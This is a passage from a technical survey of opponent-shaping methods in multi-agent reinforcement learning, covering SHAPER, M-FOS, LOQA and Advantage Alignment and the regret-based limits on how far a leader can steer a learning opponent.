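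The bound covers only the shaping of naive learners, and it gives a number of samples that is enough for this particular algorithm. Neural networks can generalise between similar policies and may need far fewer. Still, the bound explains why work after M-FOS tried to simplify the search.

### Shaping with a fixed policy

The simplest leader is a policy that stays fixed while the other player learns. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained one in *The Good Shepherd*. In the inner loop, a learner starts from random parameters and takes 50 gradient steps against the fixed policy. The outer loop then updates the policy to raise its total return over those 50 steps, and the process repeats 10,000 times.

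They built one version that differentiates through the entire learning run and another that needs no access to the learner. The second uses *evolution strategies*. It tries 256 randomly altered copies of the policy, each over a full learning run, and moves the policy towards the alterations that earned high rewards.

Across 12 symmetric two-action games, both versions matched the best comparison policy in every game except the prisoner's dilemma, where they clearly beat all the comparison policies, including tit-for-tat. The version with gradients also beat a policy trained with LOLA in that game. Evidently, a simple fixed policy leads a learner about as well as anything does in most of these games, but a more carefully designed commitment does better in the prisoner's dilemma.

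Balaguer and colleagues also gave their leader a different objective, the average welfare of four participants with unequal endowments. Each participant decides how much to pay into a common pool, which grows by a factor of 1.6, and the leader decides how to divide it. Under equal division, a participant who pays in 1 gets back only 0.4, so each does best to contribute nothing. The leader's learned rule produced higher welfare than the four alternatives, both with simulated learners and in an experiment with 236 groups of people. The human result is less reliable because many participants dropped out and the analysis had to discard 39% of responses.

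In matching pennies, a learner can exploit any fixed policy other than 50/50, so a fixed policy can at best draw against a competent learner. The M-FOS agent won 0.20 per round from a naive learner in this game because it could change its policy each time the learner caught up. LOLA, which settled towards 50/50, won 0.02 per round.

### Adapting on the way, and waiting for the end

An earlier method, Meta-MAPG, lets the shaper itself keep learning (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). It optimises only the shaper's starting policy, and both players then follow ordinary policy gradients. The gradient for the starting policy has three parts, which account for its effect on immediate play, on the shaper's own later policies, and on the other player's later policies. The third part corresponds to LOLA's shaping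 term. Performance fell when the researchers removed either the second or the third part.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the Meta-MAPG agent cooperated at first and then exploited the other player's attempts to cooperate. The rival methods defected from the start, and the other player soon defected too. In rock-paper-scissors, Meta-MAPG accepted small losses in the first two batches of games in exchange for larger wins later. When both players shared one reward, shaping added little, since the other player was already learning to do what the shaper wanted. Lu and colleagues report that Meta-MAPG handled only seven updates in the prisoner's dilemma. The rival in their tables is M-MAML, a version of Meta-MAPG that uses exact gradients to reach 100 updates.

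Even 100 updates may be too few if the opponent learns slowly. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) therefore drops discounting. Its method, FURTHER, maximises the average reward per step as time goes to infinity, so rewards received before the other player's learning settles do not affect the objective.

The clearest test of FURTHER is Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. The opponent was a Q-learner that began by choosing Stravinsky. The FURTHER agent kept choosing Bach and earned nothing until the Q-learner's estimated value for Stravinsky fell below its estimated value for Bach. From then on, the agent got its preferred outcome. An agent that also modelled the opponent's learning, but discounted the future, often chose Stravinsky instead. No discount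 factor fixed this, and training became unstable as the factor approached 1.

FURTHER also worked in larger settings, though by smaller margins. In a sumo contest between simulated robots, it won 60.6% of bouts against the discounting agent and 63.9% against one that ignored the opponent's learning. But patience helps only if the opponent eventually switches. If both players waited for the other to switch, they would both earn nothing while they waited.

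### SHAPER, and what larger games changed

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) asked which kinds of memory a shaper needs. Memory of the current episode, which they call *history*, lets an agent punish a defection. Memory of earlier episodes in the run, which they call *context*, lets it see how the opponent is learning. M-FOS splits the two between two networks. Their own method, SHAPER, uses one recurrent network that keeps its memory across episodes and clears it only when it faces a new opponent. They train it with evolution strategies.

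The table shows each shaper's score against naive learners, followed by the learner's score. Scores are per round for the first two games and per episode for the others.

| Shaper | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Coin Game | Dilemma on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
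| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

Khan and colleagues call SHAPER's policy in the prisoner's dilemma extortion-like, but the learner's score of −2.8 is well below what it could get by defecting. The two scores imply that the learner cooperated in nearly every round and SHAPER in about one in ten. Like M-FOS, SHAPER exploited a flaw in how the learner updates.

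Context mattered in a test where the opponent stopped learning after two episodes, which none of the shapers had encountered in training. SHAPER switched to the best response to the frozen policy, defecting against cooperative and uncooperative opponents alike, while the Good Shepherd kept using its shaping strategy. SHAPER scored −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version whose memory was cleared after every episode.

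The Good Shepherd has the highest score in the Coin Game column, even though it has no memory and so shouldn't be able to retaliate. Khan and colleagues found that the grid often reveals what just happened. For instance, if both players and a coin are on the same square, the players have almost certainly raced for a coin that one of them should have left alone. They also found that an experienced shaper could collect all the coins before a beginner reached any, so the beginner never got the rewards it needed to learn. In their experiments, changing the game so that each player sees the grid from its own position fixed this second problem. A high score in the older version may therefore mean that the shaper kept its opponent from learning, and Lu and colleagues' 44.26 comes from that version. M-FOS exploited its learner much less in Khan and colleagues' experiments. It left the learner a positive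 score when trained with evolution strategies, and when trained with reinforcement learning, which Lu and colleagues had used for this game, it earned only 0.94 per episode to the learner's −0.23.

The last column covers a larger game, in which players walk around an 8-by-8 grid that they can only partly see and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player catches the other in a beam, both receive payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma, with each player's mix of coins setting its probability of cooperating. In this game the shapers made both players much better off, and the naive learner earned more than M-FOS or the Good Shepherd did.

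SHAPER picked up almost all the coins early in the run, especially the defect coins. This left the learner with cooperate coins, which earned it some reward, and it came to prefer them. SHAPER influenced the learner more by changing its environment than by rewarding and punishing it.

Training any of the three shapers on this game took about five days on eight GPUs. M-FOS did much worse when trained with reinforcement learning (7.42) than with evolution strategies (15.49). Meulemans and colleagues later identified a bias in M-FOS's policy gradient.

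Khan and colleagues then matched the finished shapers with each other. All had trained only against naive learners, and none could update its weights any more:

| Row player's score against | SHAPER | Good Shepherd | M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SHAPER** | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| **Good Shepherd** | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| **M-FOS** | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

Two Good Shepherds playing each other scored zero, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners. Each Good Shepherd played a fixed strategy designed for an opponent that adapts, and neither did. SHAPER paired with a Good Shepherd gave the best joint result, perhaps because SHAPER could adapt. But memory alone didn't guarantee a good outcome. SHAPER and M-FOS both have it, and together they did little better than a naive pair.

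### More than two players

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) extended SHAPER to groups of three to five. In its prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator loses 1 and gives every other player 2. The paper added three games that differ in how many players must cooperate. In Snowdrift, everyone benefits if even one player shovels the road. In Stag Hunt and the Tragedy of the Commons, cooperation is generally worthwhile only if a majority takes part.

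A single SHAPER agent among naive learners usually raised the group's total payoff, and by more than a LOLA agent did. In three-player games it also exploited the others. Both effects weakened as the group grew, and in the larger groups neither kind of shaper reliably found better outcomes than naive learners did by themselves. One agent's behaviour is a smaller part of what each learner experiences when there are four others, so the shaper has less influence on how they learn.

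The share of players who must cooperate also matters. The Tragedy of the Commons needed three cooperators with either four or five players. If everyone acts at random, at least three cooperate 31% of the time with four players and 50% of the time with five, so cooperation is easier to discover in the larger group.

Adding more shapers had opposite effects in different games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, total payoff was highest when about a third of the group were shapers. Once they were the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell.
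- In Snowdrift, more shapers helped, because together they settled which naive learner would do the shovelling.
- In Stag Hunt and the Tragedy of the Commons, more shapers generally didn't help. Two of them managed to coordinate in a three-player game, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but larger groups failed.

The shapers in each group had evolved together and never met shapers from other groups, which should have made coordination easier. Where a majority has to cooperate, too few naive learners are left to make up that majority, so some of the shapers have to take on the burden of cooperating themselves.

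## How far a learner can protect itself against being steered (2019–2025)

M-FOS and SHAPER pushed naive learners below the payoff they could have guaranteed themselves by always defecting. Gradient ascent on a policy offers no protection against such an opponent. Other learning rules have guarantees, and since 2019 theorists have worked out how much a strategic player can still gain against them. Most of their results concern learners that choose among single-round actions, a restriction that matters a lot in the prisoner's dilemma.

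### Regret and swap regret

*Regret* compares a learner's earnings with what the best single action would have earned in every round, against the same moves by the opponent. If $u_t(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the learner chose, then

$$\text{Regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a_t).$$

*Swap regret* compares the learner's earnings with those of the best replacement rule $\varphi$, which can substitute a different action for each action the learner used:

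$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_\varphi \sum_{t=1}^T \big[u_t(\varphi(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\big].$$

Suppose a learner plays Left, Left and Right in three rounds with these payoffs (its own choices are in bold):

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | **1** | **1** | 0 | 2 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |

The learner earned 2, and no single action would have earned more, so its regret is zero. But if it had played Middle whenever it played Right, it would have earned 3, so its swap regret is 1.

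A *no-regret* learner's average regret shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. A *no-swap-regret* learner has the same guarantee for swap regret. The best-known no-regret method, *multiplicative weights* (also called Hedge), makes an action exponentially more likely as its total payoff grows. Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that with $k$ actions and payoffs that span a range $h$, the average regret of multiplicative weights after $n$ rounds is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. Gradient ascent on the probabilities of single-round actions is also no-regret if the step size is right.

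### What a leader can secure

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* how much a player can earn if it knows that its opponent is a no-regret learner. They compare this with the leader's value $V$, the highest average payoff a leader can get by committing to an action, or to a random mix of actions, when the follower makes its best reply.

The leader can get as close to $V$ as it likes against any no-regret learner by repeating a fixed commitment. In Conitzer's game, for example, the row player can commit to playing Down with probability 0.51. The learner then loses 0.02 on average each time it chooses Left instead of Right, so a learner with total regret $R$ can choose Left in at most about $50R$ rounds. Since $R$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the row player's average payoff approaches 2.49.

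Deng and colleagues proved that the leader can't do better than $V$ in the long run if any of three conditions holds:

- The two players' payoffs always add up to the same number.
- The learner has only two actions, in which case low regret implies low swap regret.
- The learner has no swap regret.

Matching pennies meets the first two conditions, and its $V$ is zero. M-FOS won 0.20 per round from a naive learner in that game, but it would win nothing in the long run from a no-regret learner. However, the ceiling doesn't protect a learner from being led. In Chicken, $V$ is the payoff for going straight while the other driver swerves, so even a no-swap-regret learner swerves against Bully.

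### Exploiting a long memory

The leader can beat $V$ when the learner has three or more actions and is *mean-based*, which means that it rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. Multiplicative weights is mean-based. Deng and colleagues proved this with the following game, here with a small payoff set to 0.1 (the leader's payoff comes first):

| | Left | Middle | Right |
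|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's value is zero. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the leader loses 2. If it commits to Bottom at most half the time, its average payoff is zero or less in every column.

The leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, instead of committing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far.

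| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader's payoff per round | Final totals for Left, Middle, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | −450, 0, 0 |

The leader earns 900, or 0.9 per round. The learner earns nothing, but the best single action would also have earned it nothing, so its regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned it 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which it played Right. The learner missed this because of Middle's losses in the first half.

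Hartline explains why the trick fails against a no-swap-regret learner. Such a learner in effect keeps a separate tally for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new tally, and after one round Middle is ahead in that tally. The learner then moves to Middle, and the leader loses 2 per round.

The general proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner plays an action $b$, the leader plays each of its moves with some frequency. If the learner has no swap regret, $b$ is a best reply to those frequencies, so the leader could have committed to them and received the same average payoff, which is therefore at most $V$. This holds for every action $b$, so the leader's average payoff over the whole game is also at most $V$.

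This protection can take a long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game where the leader's value is zero, but the leader can gain $r/\varepsilon$ per round from a learner with average swap regret $r$, where $\varepsilon$ is the small amount by which the learner prefers its better action. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the leader can gain 0.5 per round from a learner whose average swap regret is only 0.005.

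The guarantee also depends on the kind of game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) studied learners with private information, and Hartline notes that low swap regret is not enough in such games or in games with sequential moves. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), low swap regret is sufficient and, in a precise sense, necessary in standard repeated games. But if the learner has a limited budget, it can't guarantee even low ordinary regret, because it can't know whether to spend now or save for later. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) extends the question to several learners facing one strategic player.

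### Whether two protected learners should stay that way

If both players use no-swap-regret algorithms, either of them might do better by committing to a strategy first. In Conitzer's game, two such learners end up playing Up and Left, with a payoff of 1 each, though the row player could get nearly 2.5 by committing first.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) showed that when both players announce their algorithms before the game, a pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is an equilibrium only if each player already gets its leader's value, which is the most it could get by committing to a strategy first and letting the other player respond. In almost every game without an equilibrium in non-random actions, at least one player would gain by leading instead. Zero-sum games are an important exception because leading brings no advantage in them.

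A leader that does not know the learner's payoffs has to find its best commitment by experiment. Brown and colleagues found games where this takes exponentially many rounds against a particular mean-based learner. To see how that learner replies to a new action, the leader must play the action long enough to outweigh all earlier play, so each experiment has to be a constant factor longer than the last. In the same games, the number of rounds grows only polynomially against a no-swap-regret learner, even though that learner is harder to exploit.

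### The difficulty of computing the best plan

A leader that knows everything about the game and the learner still has to find the best sequence of moves. Deng and colleagues described this as a steering problem. A mean-based learner's state is the running total of each action's payoff. Each move by the leader changes these totals, and the learner's reply depends on which total is highest. They left open how to compute the best sequence.

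Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a near-optimal plan for steering a learner. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved this for learners that use multiplicative weights. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended the result to every deterministic rule for setting the learner's probabilities that meets a sufficiently strict mean-based condition. The shortfall from the best plan can be a fixed amount per round, even if the player doing the steering may randomize and the benchmark plan may not.

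The proof builds games in which the leader must prepare an option through earlier play before it can collect that option's reward. If the leader prepares two incompatible options, the learner switches to "alarm" actions that limit the reward. A near-optimal plan would therefore reveal a large set of mutually compatible options, and finding such a set is NP-hard, even approximately.

Zero-sum games are easier. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that a leader who simply makes the best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round falls short of the optimum by at most the learner's regret bound. But *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) finds that optimizing against online learners can be hard in zero-sum games when the plan must be more precise.

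Hardness protects a learner only weakly, because it applies to the worst cases among large games and only to finding a nearly optimal plan. The leader in the three-action game above earned far more than $V$ by switching only once, halfway through.

### From single actions to policies

A no-regret learner that chooses single-round actions is safe from extortion in the prisoner's dilemma, but it also can't learn to cooperate. With the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues, defecting scores 1 more than cooperating in every round. The learner's regret therefore equals the number of times it cooperated, so it must defect in nearly all rounds. In the long run, a shaper can average at most −2 per round against it.

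The naive learners in the shaping experiments adjust policies that react to earlier moves. Regret can be defined for them too, by treating each inner episode as a round and each policy as an action. Always defecting is one of the available policies, and it earns at least −2 in every episode. A learner with no regret over policies would therefore average at least −2 in the long run, which rules out results like SHAPER's, where the learner averaged −2.8.

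Guaranteeing the learner a return of at least −2 also limits the shaper's return. If the learner cooperates in a fraction $y$ of rounds and the shaper in a fraction $x$, the learner's return is $2x - y - 2$ and the shaper's is $2y - x - 2$. The learner gets at least −2 only if $x \ge y/2$, so the shaper gets at most $1.5y - 2$, which is never more than −0.5.

But a shaper also gets −0.5 from nearly complete extortion. Low regret over policies, or even low swap regret, prevents a shaper from profiting from the learner's slow adaptation, but not from committing to an extortionate policy to which the learner's best reply is to cooperate.

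The guarantee would also take too many episodes to become useful in these experiments. Suppose a learner runs multiplicative weights over a grid of 100,000 memory-one policies, with ten levels for each probability. Payoffs span a range of 3, so after the 100 episodes of an M-FOS run, the bound on average regret is about 2.0 per round, which guarantees almost nothing. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 41,000 episodes. Actual regret may be much lower than the bound. The learner would also need to know how every policy on the grid would have done in each episode.

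### Counting the opponent's reaction

Regret and swap regret assume that the opponent would have made the same moves if the learner had acted differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that this makes regret a poor measure against an opponent that adapts. They defined *policy regret*, which compares the learner with the best fixed action given how the opponent would have reacted to that action:

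$$\text{Policy regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^T u\big(a,\,g_t(a,\ldots,a)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^T u\big(a_t,\,g_t(a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $g_t$ gives the opponent's move in round $t$ as a function of the learner's earlier actions.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between ordinary regret and policy regret with two tit-for-tat players. In its prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 0.6, mutual defection 0.2, and defecting against a cooperator 1. Both players always cooperate, so each earns 0.6 per round. Ordinary regret holds the other player's moves fixed, so constant defection would have earned 1 per round, and each player's regret is 0.4 per round. Policy regret takes into account that the other player would have retaliated, which means defecting helps only in the last round. Even when the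 comparison includes strategies that react and change over time, each player's policy regret is at most 0.4 for the whole game.

Against tit-for-tat, no learner can keep both its ordinary regret and its policy regret low. Low ordinary regret requires defecting in almost every round, which earns 0.2 instead of the 0.6 from steady cooperation. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) that such conflicts exist, but that they disappear if both players use algorithms from a wide class. Liu and colleagues point out that this second result assumes the opponent's strategy barely depends on recent moves, which excludes tit-for-tat. Under that assumption, two learners that defect forever can have low policy regret, because neither would have responded if the other had cooperated.

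A learner that minimizes policy regret cooperates with tit-for-tat, but also with an extortioner. The table uses Press and Dyson's payoffs and their extortioner with an extortion factor of 3, and it lists the learner's long-run average payoff first.

| Learner choosing single-round actions | Against tit-for-tat | Against the extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| Low ordinary regret | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Low policy regret | 3, 3 | 1.91, 3.73 |

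The learner would incur policy regret of 0.91 per round if it refused to cooperate with the extortioner, so it has to cooperate to keep its policy regret low.

To discover this, the learner has to try each action long enough to see how the opponent reacts. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) formalizes the idea for an opponent that remembers the last $m$ episodes. After $m$ episodes with the same policy, the learner sees the opponent's settled response to it. The extortioner's memory also fades quickly, because for any given move by the learner, the extortioner's own last move changes the probability that it cooperates next by at most 15/26.

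Arora and colleagues proved that a learner that sees only its own payoffs can keep policy regret low against any opponent with bounded memory, but not against every opponent with unlimited memory. Against grim trigger, for example, a learner that defects once to see what happens loses the other player's cooperation forever. For the same reason, the learner can't safely test whether an extortioner would lower its extortion factor after a long refusal.

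Liu and colleagues found that limiting the opponent's memory to a fixed number of rounds isn't enough for their broader measure. The opponent can repeat a move to preserve information about the distant past, so its memory has to fade. With two players, the guarantee for one of their algorithms requires the opponent's probability of any action to vary by at most 0.125 between histories. Cooperating can then raise the opponent's probability of cooperating in the next round by at most that much. This adds at most 0.1 to the learner's payoff, while cooperating reduces it by at least 0.2, so defection remains the best reply to every opponent the guarantee covers. Another algorithm can handle tit-for-tat with occasional random moves if the opponent changes its policy slowly and the learner can see that policy.

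*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends policy regret to games where the players' actions also change the situation they face, as in the Coin Game.

### Choosing which outcomes to allow

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes a learning algorithm by its *menu*, the set of long-run average outcomes an opponent can bring about against it. The learner picks an algorithm without knowing the opponent's payoffs, and the opponent then picks its favourite outcome from the menu.

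All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, made up of the outcomes where the learner best-replies to the leader's commitment and mixtures of these. The menu of any other no-regret algorithm includes these outcomes and may include more, such as the one in which the leader earned 0.9 per round. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better than a no-swap-regret algorithm against some opponents without doing worse against others. In large classes of games, however, another algorithm does at least as well as multiplicative weights against every opponent and better against some.

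A larger menu can still be good for the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite contract problems in which both sides gain when the learner can be manipulated. They also show how to add outcomes to a menu. The opponent signals at the start which outcome it wants, and both players follow a schedule that produces it. If the opponent departs from the schedule, the learner switches to its original algorithm for the rest of the game.

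In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner could use this construction to offer a menu containing mutual cooperation and every outcome in which the learner defects. This menu excludes extortion, and with the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues, nothing on it gives the learner less than −2. A self-interested opponent would choose mutual cooperation, which gives it −1, because it can get at most −2 when the learner defects. Under mutual cooperation, the learner's ordinary regret is 1 per round, so a no-regret algorithm cannot offer this menu. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) proves that in some games, every nearly optimal commitment to an algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

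A learner can therefore adapt and still be hard to exploit, but it has to decide in advance which outcomes to refuse. This commitment is much like Godfather's, and it helps the learner only if the opponent adapts to it. Against an extortioner that never changes its policy, the learner ends in mutual defection and misses the 0.91 per round it could have gained by giving in.

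## Shaping through estimated values, rewards and beliefs (2023–2026)

LOLA and POLA differentiate through the opponent's updates, while M-FOS and SHAPER train on thousands of complete learning runs. Both approaches require a lot of computation when the policies are neural networks. From 2023, researchers, many at the Montreal AI institute Mila, looked for something simpler to model than the opponent's weights. Most of their methods estimate an action's value to the opponent, and one models the opponent's beliefs.

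### The long-run value of a pair of policies

*Meta-Value Learning* stays closest to the earlier shapers. Its agents, called MeVa, take small gradient steps as LOLA agents do, but they follow the slope of the *meta-value*. This is the return that a pair of policies earns now plus the discounted returns after every later update. If $\theta_t$ holds both players' parameters after $t$ updates and $f$ is agent 1's ordinary return,

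$$V(\theta_t) = f(\theta_t) + \gamma\,V(\theta_{t+1}), \qquad \theta^1_{t+1} = \theta^1_t + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V(\theta_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ discounts learning updates, not rounds of play. A neural network learns $V$ from simulated learning runs. Training moves the network's estimate for each pair of policies towards the return plus its estimate for the next pair. The runs contain the players' actual updates, so the agent doesn't have to assume a naive opponent.

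Looking far ahead helps in a game where each player picks one number and learning can settle at either of two points. Both players prefer the same point, but neither can get there alone. Naive learners settle at whichever point is nearer, and LOLA reaches the better one from only slightly more starting positions. With $\gamma$ above 0.9, pairs of MeVa learners reached it from every starting position tested.

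In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, MeVa averaged −0.55 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.00. These scores are close to the −0.5 and −2 that complete extortion would give in the earlier copying example. Two MeVa learners cooperated, averaging −1.05 each. In matching pennies, MeVa won 0.24 per round against a naive learner and 0.30 against LOLA. Extortion is impossible in matching pennies because the game is zero-sum, so these gains must have come from exploiting how the opponents learn.

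The method still needs the opponent's parameters, because its value network takes all of both players' parameters as input. This is easy when each player has five parameters but very hard when the players are neural networks.

### Training against the best reply

In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) modelled the end point of the opponent's learning, a best response to the agent, instead of the whole learning process. They trained a second network, the *detective*, to earn as much reward as it could against many versions of the agent. The agent then trained against the detective, as a leader would against a follower who plays the best response.

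The detective needs information about the agent's policy, but reading the agent's weights would be impractical, so it runs short simulations. For each possible move, it plays that move, follows it with random moves, and records the reward it receives against the agent. In the Coin Game it uses 16 simulations of four steps. The results depend on the agent's policy, so the agent can differentiate through them to find how a change in its own behaviour would change the detective's reply.

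On its own, this training produced agents that exploited their opponent's rationality. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, they defected first and then copied the other player, so two of them would defect in every round. When trained with exact returns, they learned extortion. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore added a second kind of training, in which the agent plays a copy of itself and adjusts both sides to raise its return. They prove that in symmetric games this is equivalent to two players sharing their rewards.

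With the addition, the agents learned tit-for-tat in the dilemma. In the Coin Game they averaged 0.33 against copies of themselves, close to the 0.34 that unconditional cooperators get. The cooperation between copies therefore came from a shared objective, and the best-reply training taught the agents to retaliate.

### Acting on the opponent's action values

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, dropped the detective and assumed a simple rule for the opponent's behaviour. If $Q^2(s,b)$ is the return that agent 2 can expect after taking action $b$ in situation $s$, then agent 2 chooses $b$ with probability

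$$\hat\pi^2(b\mid s) = \frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}.$$

Agent 1 influences these values through its later moves. Suppose both players start by playing at random, and agent 1 begins to defect more often after agent 2 defects. Defecting is now worth less to agent 2, so the formula predicts that agent 2 will defect less. Agent 1 estimates this effect from the rewards that followed agent 2's action in an ordinary episode, without simulated updates or second derivatives.

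LOQA agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, they averaged a reward of 0.30 when playing each other, compared with 0.35 for full cooperation. Training took two hours on one GPU, while POLA took eight. On larger grids, retaliating takes more steps, so agents are less likely to discover it by chance. Aghajohari and colleagues tested whether agents could both cooperate with copies of themselves and lose little to an opponent that always defects. Every LOQA run passed on grids up to 6 by 6, and all but one passed at 7 by 7. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on any grid larger than 3 by 3.

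LOQA trains by self-play against current and past versions of the same agent. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* argues that LOQA had therefore been shown to shape only other LOQA agents. LOQA's developers also concede that it can't shape opponents that don't act on action values.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA to a change in one quantity of an ordinary policy gradient. An *advantage* $A^i_t$ measures how much better the moves in round $t$ turned out for player $i$ than player $i$ could have expected in that situation. A naive policy gradient weights each action by the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses this weight instead:

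$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

- $A^1_t$ is agent 1's own advantage now, the naive part.
- The sum in brackets is agent 1's past advantage. It is positive if the episode has so far gone better than expected for agent 1, and recent rounds count most.
- $A^2_t$ is agent 2's advantage now, which depends partly on what agent 1 has just done.
- $\beta$ is the weight on shaping. In the derivation it measures how closely agent 2's choices follow its action values.
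- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The product comes from asking how agent 1 can get agent 2 to repeat a helpful action. Suppose agent 2's action $b_k$ in round $k$ was good for agent 1. Agent 2 will choose it more often if its value to agent 2 rises, and that value includes everything agent 2 earns afterwards. In a later round $t$, agent 1 can raise it by doing something good for agent 2. In symbols,

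$$A^1_k\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2(b_k\mid s_k) \approx \beta A^1_k\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2(s_k,b_k) \approx \beta A^1_k\sum_{t>k}\gamma^{t-k}A^2_t\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The first approximation ignores the denominator of LOQA's formula. The second is an ordinary policy gradient for agent 2's return, estimated from one episode. Each of agent 1's actions $a_t$ thus gets credit for agent 2's present advantage multiplied by agent 1's earlier advantages.

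The signs of the two factors give four cases. The last column shows when each arises in the second round of a prisoner's dilemma between players who have so far cooperated half the time.

| Agent 1's past advantage | Agent 2's present advantage | Shaping makes agent 1's action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely | Agent 2 cooperated, and agent 1 now cooperates |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely | Agent 2 cooperated, and agent 1 now defects |
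| Negative | Positive | Less likely | Agent 2 defected, and agent 1 now cooperates |
| Negative | Negative | More likely | Agent 2 defected, and agent 1 now defects |

With the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues, these players expect −1.5 per round. If both cooperate in the first round, agent 1 gets −1, an advantage of 0.5. In the second round, cooperating instead of defecting lowers agent 1's own advantage by 1 and raises agent 2's by 2, whatever agent 2 does. Without discounting, it therefore changes agent 1's modified advantage by $-1 + 2\beta \times$ (past advantage). For $\beta = 2$:

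| First round | Agent 1's past advantage | Change from cooperating in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.5 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Only agent 2 cooperated | 1.5 | −1 + 6 = 5 |
| Only agent 1 cooperated | −1.5 | −1 − 6 = −7 |
| Both defected | −0.5 | −1 − 2 = −3 |

Agent 1 thus learns to cooperate exactly when agent 2 has cooperated, as in tit-for-tat. In every row, a naive learner ($\beta = 0$) loses 1 by cooperating. For $\beta$ below 1, agent 1 would still learn to defect after mutual cooperation, so reciprocity requires a large enough weight on shaping.

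Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's shaping term is a sum of products of the two players' advantages, except that it gives less weight to actions agent 2 already takes often. LOLA's term also has this form, under an assumption about how agent 2's parameters control its actions.

They also proved that the shaping term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, because the actions in use there have no advantage over one another, and they present this as a guarantee of stability. But mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the rule does not move the players away from it once both always defect. In the copying example, LOLA still had a gradient towards reciprocity at that point. Training includes a bonus for random play, which should make it harder for a pair to settle into mutual defection.

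### Results in three games

Advantage Alignment needs agent 2's rewards to estimate $A^2_t$, but it does not need agent 2's parameters. Duque and colleagues trained agents by self-play, froze them, and matched them with other policies.

In the Coin Game, Advantage Alignment played against LOQA, POLA, M-FOS, a random player, a player that always cooperated and one that always defected. It did about as well as LOQA. It cooperated with itself and with the constant cooperator, and the constant defector didn't exploit it.

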